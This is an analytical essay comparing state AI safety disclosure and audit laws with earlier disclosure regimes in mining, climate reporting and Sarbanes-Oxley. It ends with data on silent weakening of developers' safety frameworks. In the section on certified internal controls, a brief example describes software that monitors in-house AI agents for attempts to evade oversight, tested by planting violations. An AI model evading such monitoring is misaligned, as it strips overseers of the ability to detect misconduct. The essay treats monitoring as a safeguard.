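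Some figures in the US Toxics Release Inventory may be inaccurate. Factories report their own releases of toxic chemicals to this public register, and over the years they reported large drops in air emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared those reports with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) pollution monitors, which did not always show similar drops.

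De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of real measurements, about 30 per cent of the figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a similar declining pattern, accurate factory reports should too. A different pattern in the reports would suggest guesswork, rounding or invention.

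Reports and monitors can disagree even when factories report honestly, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from businesses that do not have to report, and a factory may change how it estimates its emissions from one year to the next. Self-reporting can also improve. In a study of a major 2001 EPA rule change, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found evidence that reports of lead emissions had become more accurate. But we cannot tell from the fall in reported emissions alone how much less pollution factories released. The same caution applies to system cards, because the developer usually runs the tests, or chooses who runs them, and writes up the results.

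### The conditions for success, and the AI laws

Disclosure appears to work best when it covers a measured outcome in a standard format, reaches readers who can respond, and uses data the company does not control. The AI laws meet most of these conditions poorly.

| Law | What readers learn | Format | Who can respond | Who produces the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety filings | Citations and injuries | Set items in SEC filings | Investors | Government inspectors for citations, mines for injuries |
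| Restaurant grades | Hygiene score | Letter on a card | Diners | County inspectors |
| Water reports | Violations and contaminant levels | Yearly report | Customers, though few can switch | Mostly the suppliers |
| Surgery report cards | Patients' outcomes | Results for each hospital or surgeon | Patients and their doctors | States, from hospital data |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Quantities released | Standard form | Local residents and investors | Factories |
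| State AI laws | Descriptions of methods and summaries of tests | Prose on ten topics | Mainly business customers, investors, researchers and legislators | Developers, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 |

AI safety disclosure laws lack a measured outcome, and adding one would be hard. A framework describes what a developer does about catastrophic risk, but no one can yet measure how much risk remains. Incident reports are the nearest equivalent to a mine's injury record, but California keeps them confidential. Even a public count would be hard to interpret, because a developer that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents.

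A standard format would be easier to create. Developers' frameworks must all cover the same ten topics, but they don't have to measure risk in the same way, so it may be impossible to compare two developers' thresholds for biological risk. Lawmakers could require every developer to report the same tests. The heart-surgery results suggest developers would then concentrate on those tests, which would help only if the tests measured the real danger.

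The AI laws do better on whether disclosures have readers who can respond to them. The water studies suggest that disclosure can work even when readers can't take their business elsewhere, and researchers, journalists and legislators already follow the largest developers closely. Investors could matter too, since a serious incident might cost them money. The mine study suggests that they would give safety information more attention if it appeared in the financial filings they already read.

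AI disclosure laws may differ most from these earlier laws in their lack of independent data. Government inspectors wrote the mine citations and scored the restaurants, whereas SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a developer's systems. Companies may not disclose what the law requires if they expect no one to check. Peters and Romi (2013), cited by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, found 72 per cent non-compliance with a US rule that makes companies disclose environmental penalties in their SEC filings. Illinois will bring in outside auditors, but the state prescribes no safety methods, so they will have nothing like the Los Angeles restaurant inspectors' fixed list of deductions, which took off 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches.

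Mines, restaurants and water suppliers also had to meet detailed safety standards before the disclosure laws applied to them. Los Angeles, for example, could close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. The studies of these industries therefore estimate what disclosure adds to ordinary regulation. The AI laws use disclosure where no comparable standards exist. In that respect they are more like the surgery report cards and the Toxics Release Inventory, which had the more troubling results. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give little reason to expect large gains from disclosure alone.

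Christensen, Hail and Leuz are similarly cautious about generalising. Most of the successful laws they reviewed dealt with a few specific items, and they doubt that the results carry over to broad reporting duties. They use airline safety to illustrate the limits of disclosure. The United States gave the Federal Aviation Administration wide powers to regulate safety directly, rather than making airlines publish safety information and leaving passengers to choose between them. Christensen, Hail and Leuz think disclosure would be a poor substitute in such a complex field. Customers are unlikely to find the catastrophic risks of an AI model any easier to judge.

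## Evidence from climate and ESG disclosure

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports cover matters such as a company's pollution, working conditions and management. Among them, climate-risk reports are the closest corporate equivalent of AI safety frameworks. Companies write these reports themselves, mostly in prose, about harms that may be decades away, and no single figure measures how well a company is managing them. Many companies follow the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international group of companies and investors. The recommendations divide the subject into governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. SB 53's ten topics similarly combine internal governance with thresholds and mitigations.

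The analogy fails in one important respect, because companies can measure greenhouse gases in tonnes but catastrophic AI risk has no such measure. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) point out in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* that emissions are unusual even within ESG. Most other ESG subjects, such as good labour practices, have no accepted measure, so improvements are hard to establish or verify. Researchers can therefore test whether emissions reporting changed what companies did, but with narrative reports they can often test only what companies wrote.

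### Counting emissions

Since 2013, UK law has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. They used emissions figures from factories and other sites in the EU's carbon market, where accredited third parties verify them. They left out power stations because a new British carbon charge would have distorted the result.

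The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, so they had not simply produced less. Their profit margins did not change significantly. As with the American mines, the figures for each site were already public. The law mainly saved readers the work of tracing the sites to their owners and adding up the figures.

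However, the gap between UK companies and the rest closed after only about two years. Witney (2026), in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, reviews the British studies and calls the reductions persistent, but Downar and colleagues' year-by-year estimates don't support that. Companies elsewhere may have caught up, particularly after an EU directive extended non-financial reporting in 2017. UK companies may also have run out of cheap ways to cut emissions. Witney cites research suggesting that companies in energy-intensive industries cut emissions to lower their costs. An AI developer might likewise adopt a monitoring system because it also catches expensive software faults, but not adopt methods that would protect only other people.

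In the United States, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large industrial sites to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The most common threshold is 25,000 tonnes a year. Sites began measuring in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the data until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of publication from the effect of measurement.

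After their emissions data were published, American sites cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent relative to Canadian sites, which were already reporting publicly. Their emissions did not change significantly when they only measured them and reported them privately to the EPA. The finding about private reporting is less certain, because Tomar had to estimate what the sites had emitted before 2010. It still matters for SB 53, under which incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk go to Cal OES in confidence.

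Rival companies appear to have been the most important readers of the published data. Sites that looked carbon-intensive compared with their competitors later made larger cuts, and emissions within each industry became more similar. Cuts were also larger in states whose senators favoured climate action, which suggests managers were worried about future legislation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

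This result is encouraging for AI disclosure laws because it does not depend on readers acting to protect themselves, as diners and water customers do. Disclosure could work if engineers at one developer read a rival's system card, noticed a test that would catch something their own tests miss, and copied it. The American sites could compare fuel use and emissions furnace by furnace, but system cards rarely allow comparisons that exact, and developers may leave out the details a rival would need.

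The sites certified their own reports, so some of the fall might reflect more favourable accounting. The EPA checked the reports electronically but, at the time of Tomar's study, had never taken enforcement action under the programme. However, American companies increased their capital spending relative to Canadian ones, which is consistent with real changes to their plants.

### Moving emissions out of sight

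Tomar excluded power plants, whose emissions the government already tracked. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) covers those plants from 2004 to 2018. Plants in the reporting programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent relative to plants outside it. The estimated reduction was about 10 per cent for plants owned by publicly traded companies, so investors may have mattered more here than in the industries Tomar studied.

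But Yang and colleagues found no detectable reduction across each company's whole set of plants. Some companies owned both plants that had to report and smaller plants that did not. At the smaller plants, emission rates rose by an estimated 25 to 56 per cent relative to those of companies with no reporting plants. They conclude that companies moved emissions to places where they did not have to disclose them.

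The size of the shift is uncertain because few companies in the comparison had no reporting plants. Natural gas also became much cheaper during these years, which gave coal plants a reason to switch fuel whether or not they had to report. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies subject to the programme improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but not their absolute emissions.

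A researcher who had looked only at the reporting power plants would have called the programme a success. Someone who judged SB 53 only by system cards could make the same mistake if a developer tested its public models more carefully while moving its riskiest work to models it used only in-house.

### Describing climate risk

The record is weaker where companies describe their approach instead of reporting a quantity. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) examined six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that had publicly endorsed the TCFD recommendations. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to recognise passages on each of the four TCFD subjects, and measured how much of each report those passages took up. Some of the reports predated the recommendations.

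Between 2017 and 2020, the share of text on these subjects rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. According to a summary by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold, most of the increase was in governance and risk management, which companies can cover by describing committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need to judge how exposed a company is. Bingler and colleagues suggest that many companies had simply rearranged existing information under the new headings.

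These companies were following voluntary recommendations, whereas SB 53 is mandatory. France had required detailed climate-risk reporting from large financial institutions since 2016, and French companies disclosed much more, including on strategy and metrics. This suggests that mandatory reporting can fill gaps in what companies disclose, though France may differ from other countries in other ways. It does not show whether French companies managed climate risk better.

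The same team later searched 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 for "cheap talk", meaning climate commitments too vague to hold a company to. Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022), in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, found less of it where investors had pressed particular companies directly on climate. Companies that had only signed up to a voluntary disclosure framework remained prone to it. Cheap talk was also correlated with faster growth in emissions, according to a summary of the study in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025). This suggests that vagueness can be a warning sign, though it does not show that vague writing leads to worse conduct.

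The length of a climate report is a poor guide to a company's performance. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research that uses software to analyse such reports, describes several studies in which heavier emitters disclosed more about the climate. Heavy emitters have more to explain, but they may also have more need to repair their image. AI developers with the riskiest models might write the longest frameworks for either reason.

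### A law that accepted "no steps"

A company can satisfy some disclosure laws by reporting that it has done nothing. Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their business and supply chains. The statement must describe the steps the company took that year or say that it took none. The Act suggests topics for the statement but does not require companies to cover them. If a company publishes no statement, the government's only formal remedy is to ask a court to order one.

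An independent review commissioned by the government reported in 2019 that an estimated 40 per cent of eligible companies were not complying with the Act. It recommended ending the option to report having taken no steps. Three years later the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British company reporting, examined 100 large listed companies and found that about one in ten had no statement. The improvement may partly reflect the sample, since the biggest listed companies attract more scrutiny than the thousands of smaller ones the Act also covers.

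The review's estimate measures whether companies published statements, so we can learn little from it about whether workers were better off. Slavery in a distant supplier's factory is hard to detect and, as with AI incidents, a company that looks harder will probably find more.

SB 53 is stricter than section 54 because it requires a large frontier developer to have a framework and follow it. But the difference is smaller on individual topics. A developer can admit that it seldom uses outside evaluators, much as a British retailer could admit under section 54 that it had not checked its suppliers.

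### How long disclosure mandates last

Governments have weakened several climate disclosure rules within a few years of adopting them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a climate rule for listed companies in March 2024, suspended it the following month after legal challenges, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for most types of site. The EU's 2022 sustainability reporting directive was due to cover about 50,000 companies, but EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover.

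California has two climate disclosure laws, and the split between them matches the one in the research. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, and state regulators set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to describe their climate-related financial risks. Business groups challenged both laws, arguing that they unconstitutionally compel speech. In November 2025 a federal appeals court suspended enforcement of SB 261 while it considered the case, but declined to suspend SB 253. The interim order does not settle the constitutional question, but SB 53 also makes companies describe risks in their own words, so a developer could try a similar argument against it.

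Witney reports that the UK government, by contrast, was consulting on stronger reporting standards and on requiring some companies to adopt climate transition plans. SB 53 covers far fewer companies than the EU directive did, and complaints about the cost of compliance are less persuasive from some of the world's richest developers.

A disclosure mandate may lose some of its effect while still in force if companies expect it to be overturned. If American sites cut emissions partly because they feared stricter laws, as Tomar's results suggest, they would have had less reason to do so once such laws looked unlikely. Similarly, an AI developer that expects Congress to override SB 53 soon could update its framework cheaply but would have less reason to build an expensive testing programme.

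### Which record SB 53 resembles

| Feature | Emissions reporting | Narrative climate and slavery reporting | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Quantities of gas | Descriptions of risks, policies and procedures | Descriptions of methods, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Common unit | Tonnes | None for most topics | None |
| Outside verification | Accredited verifiers in the EU's carbon market, electronic checks in the US programme | Little | None required |
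| Use to rivals | Detailed comparison of similar sites | Limited | Some, mainly through system cards |
| Duty to follow the published text | Not applicable to a quantity | Generally none | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Main gap | Sites below the threshold | Topics a company covers vaguely or omits | Models used only in-house |

The disclosures SB 53 requires are mostly narrative. Experience with the TCFD suggests that developers will write in most detail about committees, responsibilities and procedures, and in least detail about the thresholds and results that would let outsiders judge their risk. SB 53 requires them to address all of these subjects, but they may still say little about some of them. Comparing the documents will also require much judgement, and even professional ESG raters often disagree about the same company.

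System cards resemble emissions reports more than frameworks do, because they often contain test scores. Rivals can compare scores if they ran the same test under similar conditions, so publishing system cards is more likely to spread methods than publishing frameworks. But a tonne of carbon dioxide is part of the harm that emissions-reporting laws are meant to reduce, whereas a score measures a model's performance on a test, and a developer can improve it by choosing an easier test.

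SB 53's legal force is the strongest reason to expect different results from those of voluntary climate reporting. Companies that endorsed the TCFD recommendations faced no fines under them for failing to do what their reports described. However, SB 53 does not require executives to certify that their framework works, although American law requires this for financial controls.

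## Certified internal controls compared with descriptive disclosure

An AI developer can describe a safety procedure accurately without knowing whether it works. For example, its framework might describe software that monitors its in-house AI agents for attempts to evade oversight. A named executive certifies the monitoring by signing a statement that the company tested it this year and found it effective. An outside auditor attests to it by planting some violations, checking how many the software catches and signing an opinion on the result. Signing gives the executive and the auditor a personal reason to look for failures before they sign.

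### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It deals with internal controls, the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who orders goods cannot also approve the payment.

Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses. Another section requires a second certification and makes it a crime to sign one knowing it is false, with up to 20 years in prison for doing so wilfully.

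Section 404(a) requires management to assess the controls every year. Managers cannot call the controls effective if they find a "material weakness", a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts going uncaught. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to examine the controls and report separately. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from this audit. The exemption covers companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

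A separate law requires listed companies to maintain adequate accounting controls, so a company that discloses a weakness must still fix it. In January 2019 the SEC penalised four companies that had reported material weaknesses year after year without fixing them, including one that had done so for a decade. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for developers that admit to poor safeguards.

### What the audits cost and what they change

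Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, estimated the cost of section 404 by comparing American companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold. Companies above it had to comply from late 2004, while smaller ones could wait. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference between them probably reflects the law. Iliev found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

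These estimates combine management's assessment with the auditor's, because the smaller companies could postpone both. They also come from the first years, when costs were probably highest. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of the audit expected it to become cheaper once companies had set up their controls and only had to maintain them. GAO found that compliance was proportionally more burdensome for smaller companies, so cost is a weaker objection to auditing AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

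Companies exempt from section 404(b) must still assess their own controls, so they provide a test of certification without an auditor. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that these companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. The study compared the growth in fees at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018). Ge and colleagues weighed the saving against an estimated $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix their weak controls, and estimated that undisclosed weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

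A delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money from people who buy too early to people who sell in time, whereas poor performance is a real loss, so the two costs should not be added together. The loss from poor performance alone was nearly twice the saving in fees. The figures are rough because nobody can directly observe an unreported weakness. They still suggest that auditors affect what companies do as well as what they disclose, since the loss came from problems that companies had not fixed.

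In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from audits of their internal controls. Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, found that exempted companies rarely bought the audit, and inferred that they did not think it worth the price. Under the unravelling argument, companies with good controls should have bought it to stand out.

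Auditors' work on internal controls also needs to be checked. By 2009 auditors were reporting fewer weak controls, and the SEC suspected that they were overlooking problems, according to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* The paper examines inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of controls, the firm then issued more adverse opinions, especially to clients whose accounts were misstated. No comparable body inspects auditors of AI safety.

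Even an adverse opinion is only a weak sign of fraud. The American Accounting Association (2017) described a study of about 14,000 auditors' opinions on larger companies. About 1,500 reported a material weakness, and in 127 of those cases legal action revealed fraud within the next three years.

### Companies that admitted their weaknesses

Certification depends on executives being willing to report bad news. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied what happened to executives who did, using a sample of 659 companies that had to correct their published accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 admitted one only when they announced the correction.

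If the law worked as intended, the companies that had kept quiet should have suffered more. The study found no evidence that they did. As reported in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, companies that had given early warning were generally worse off:

| Outcome | How much more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
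| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or finance chief | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

These comparisons allow for the size and duration of the error and for the stock market's reaction. The pattern also held among companies with evidence of intentional misstatement.

In the UConn School of Business paper *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice and colleagues argue that reporting a weakness can expose executives to legal risk, because they cannot easily claim later that they were unaware of it. Investors who sue over misreporting must establish intent, and the SEC also finds it easier to pursue managers who knew.

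The study includes only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, so it does not show that candour is a bad policy overall. It leaves out companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to correct their accounts, and those companies may have benefited from reporting it. The early reporters may also have had worse weaknesses in ways that the comparison missed.

AI developers face a similar incentive. If a developer writes in a system card that its monitoring misses some kinds of misconduct, a plaintiff can later use the passage to show that the company knew. A developer that never measured the gap can more easily rely on SB 53's good-faith exemption. Strict commitments can create the same pressure inside a company. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, as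 saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

Lawmakers who want honest reports therefore have to make hiding a weakness worse for a developer than admitting it. They could reduce penalties for weaknesses that developers report promptly and increase them for those that an auditor or an incident exposes.

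### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, already requires annual certification under its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, which has applied to banks, insurers and other licensed financial companies since 2017. By 15 April each year, a company must certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year. If it did not, it must instead acknowledge this, identify the requirements it failed to meet and give a timetable for meeting them. Since amendments in 2023, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer have both had to sign.

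The department has penalised companies for false certificates. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a broker that also sold insurance, agreed to pay $3 million after the department concluded that it had falsely certified its compliance for 2019, when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). In 2022 the cruise operator Carnival, which was licensed to sell insurance, agreed to pay $5 million in a case that included improper certificates. Robinhood Crypto agreed to pay $30 million the same year, mostly because of wider failings in its anti-money-laundering controls, though the department also found that it should not have certified compliance.

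The cases show that the department is willing to compare a signed statement with a company's actual systems, but they do not establish that signing made companies more secure. Each penalty covered several violations, so none shows the penalty for a false certificate alone. The National Securities and Carnival cases followed security breaches, so they provide little evidence of how often the department catches false certificates at companies that have not been breached.

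The comparison is possible because the regulation contains specific requirements, such as yearly penetration tests (simulated attacks) and multi-factor authentication. An investigator can check whether a company met them. A certificate under the RAISE Act would be harder to judge because the developer chooses most of the measures it would be certifying.

### What the AI laws leave unsigned

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a named executive to certify that safety procedures work, or an outsider to check them. Both require large developers to describe their use of third parties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a self-described policy commitment rather than a duty to be audited. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and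 Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but the final law omits them.

| Regime | Who signs | What they vouch for | Standard they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 404(a) | Chief executive and finance chief | Accurate reports, evaluated controls | Legal definition of a material weakness |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404(b) | Independent auditor | Effective controls | The same definition, under national auditing standards |
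| New York cybersecurity regulation | Top executive and security chief | Material compliance during the year | Measures set by the state |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | Nothing | The developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Lead auditor | Audit findings on compliance and internal controls | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework |

The New York department may be the most likely to close this gap. It has rule-making power under the RAISE Act and years of experience with certificates, but it would probably face a dispute over whether the Act lets it require them.

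### The Illinois audits

The Illinois General Assembly's Act requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have relevant competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as listed companies do.

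The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. That section requires the developer to implement its framework and comply with it, so the auditor should look for evidence that promised tests took place. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check this properly, the auditor would have to compare the claims in a system card with the underlying test records. Incident reporting is outside the required audit because a different section covers it, although the auditor can examine whether the developer followed its own incident response plan.

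The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may impose security measures, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. These measures could protect model weights from theft, but strict limits on notes would make it harder to document a finding that the developer disputes.

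The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their safety duties. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers prepare by creating escalation procedures for incidents, appointing a chief AI safety officer or setting up board oversight. Such changes before 2028 would be early evidence that the law affects how a developer organises safety work, though not necessarily how it tests models.

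The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact the published copy, and the Act allows the same redactions when officials ask for access.

Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but those do not specify how to judge whether a test for biological risk was good enough.

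### California's two audit laws

The two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring AI developers to hire them. SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says developers need not hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary.

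AB 1405 creates a registry that auditors must join from 2029 if they check AI companies' compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. Auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the client for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to discourage auditors from being lenient in the hope of being hired.

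Exempt companies rarely bought audits of their financial controls, which suggests that voluntary demand for AI audits could be low. SB 813 offers developers one incentive to get them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Large developers face bigger lawsuits than small listed companies, so they may value that protection more. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both bills.

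California has made some AI audits compulsory. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another September law, SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The auditors will check compliance with specific duties, including default limits on how long a child can chat.

### Auditing a standard the company wrote

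Gallagher objects that an audit of a developer against its own framework may check very little. Anthropic, for example, wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed this document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

Audits could even make weaker frameworks look better. If one developer promises an outside test before every release but skips the test for one release in ten, its auditor may have to report a material deviation, which the developer must publish. A second developer that promises only to "consider" outside testing can pass without arranging any, as long as it records each decision in a memo. A reader who compares only the verdicts will prefer the second developer. The first has made itself easier to blame, as did the companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley study that admitted weak controls.

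An audit does not strengthen a weak framework, but critics, customers and legislators can read a promise to "consider" a measure and criticise it without access to the company. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer ran a test it promised, and an audit can check that. The Illinois audit is therefore a reasonable remedy for decoupling, the gap between a developer's stated policy and its practice, but a poor one for vague commitments.

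To deal with vagueness, someone other than the developer has to define failure. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an expert non-profit body writes the accounting rules under the SEC's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

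Sarbanes-Oxley suggests a way to address Ball's concern. Companies design their own financial controls, with no list of required ones in the law, but they cannot choose what counts as a material weakness. An AI law could likewise let developers choose their methods while defining a material weakness as, for example, a reasonable possibility that a model with a dangerous capability would reach users without adequate safeguards. Auditors would still have to judge whether safeguards were adequate, and they have far less experience with AI safeguards than with accounts.

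An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have gone further, creating a commission and allowing auditors to assess models against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the state's power to develop standards, a change that the software trade association BSA welcomed. The bill still requires working groups to be convened, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. If the groups agree on any, Illinois auditors could ask how a developer had taken them into account, since the developer's framework must describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices.

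## How published frameworks changed before and after January 2026

An auditor who checks a developer against its own safety framework uses the current version, so the auditor has no reason to look for promises the developer has dropped since the previous one. The most detailed evidence of how developers revise these frameworks comes from Zhu, who compared successive versions promise by promise in September 2026.

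### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also collected whatever each developer had published about its revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a "redline" (a copy with every edit marked). Five of the twelve had published only one version, so the results cover the other seven: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

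Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the developer takes on a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may". Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each commitment, or moved it to another document. A change counts as material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a commitment at the same strength is not. A change that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another counts as a weakening.

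The next step was to read only the developer's account of the revision. A change is "announced" if that account tells readers that this commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partly announced" if readers learn which kind of commitment changed but not how, and "silent" if they learn neither. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

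lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In April 2025 OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy. It fully announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share not fully announced (the strict rate) is (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57, and the share not announced at all (the lenient rate) is 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24. One of the unannounced changes concerned outside testing. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, but the new version had only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. OpenAI did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

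### Most changes were hard to find, and most weakened a promise

Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Across those eight, Zhu found that 252 of 392 material changes (64 per cent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 per cent) on the lenient one. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so there is no rate of silent changes for them.

| Revision | Date | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
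|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Oct 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 0.56 |
| xAI, between drafts | Feb 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Apr 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 |
| xAI | Aug 2025 | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | None |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 0.75 |
| xAI | Dec 2025 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | None |
| Microsoft | Feb 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.86 |
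| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 0.67 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Apr 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 0.67 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Apr 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0.48 |
| xAI | Jun 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Jul 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 0.71 |

When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it in 75 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent excluding changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which neither figure counts. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

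On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings, which is why Zhu thinks the record fits decoupling. On the lenient reading, the rates are 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but with weakenings they more often named the subject without saying in which direction it had changed. In September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind dropped a numerical example (a doubling in the speed of AI progress) from one of its thresholds and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

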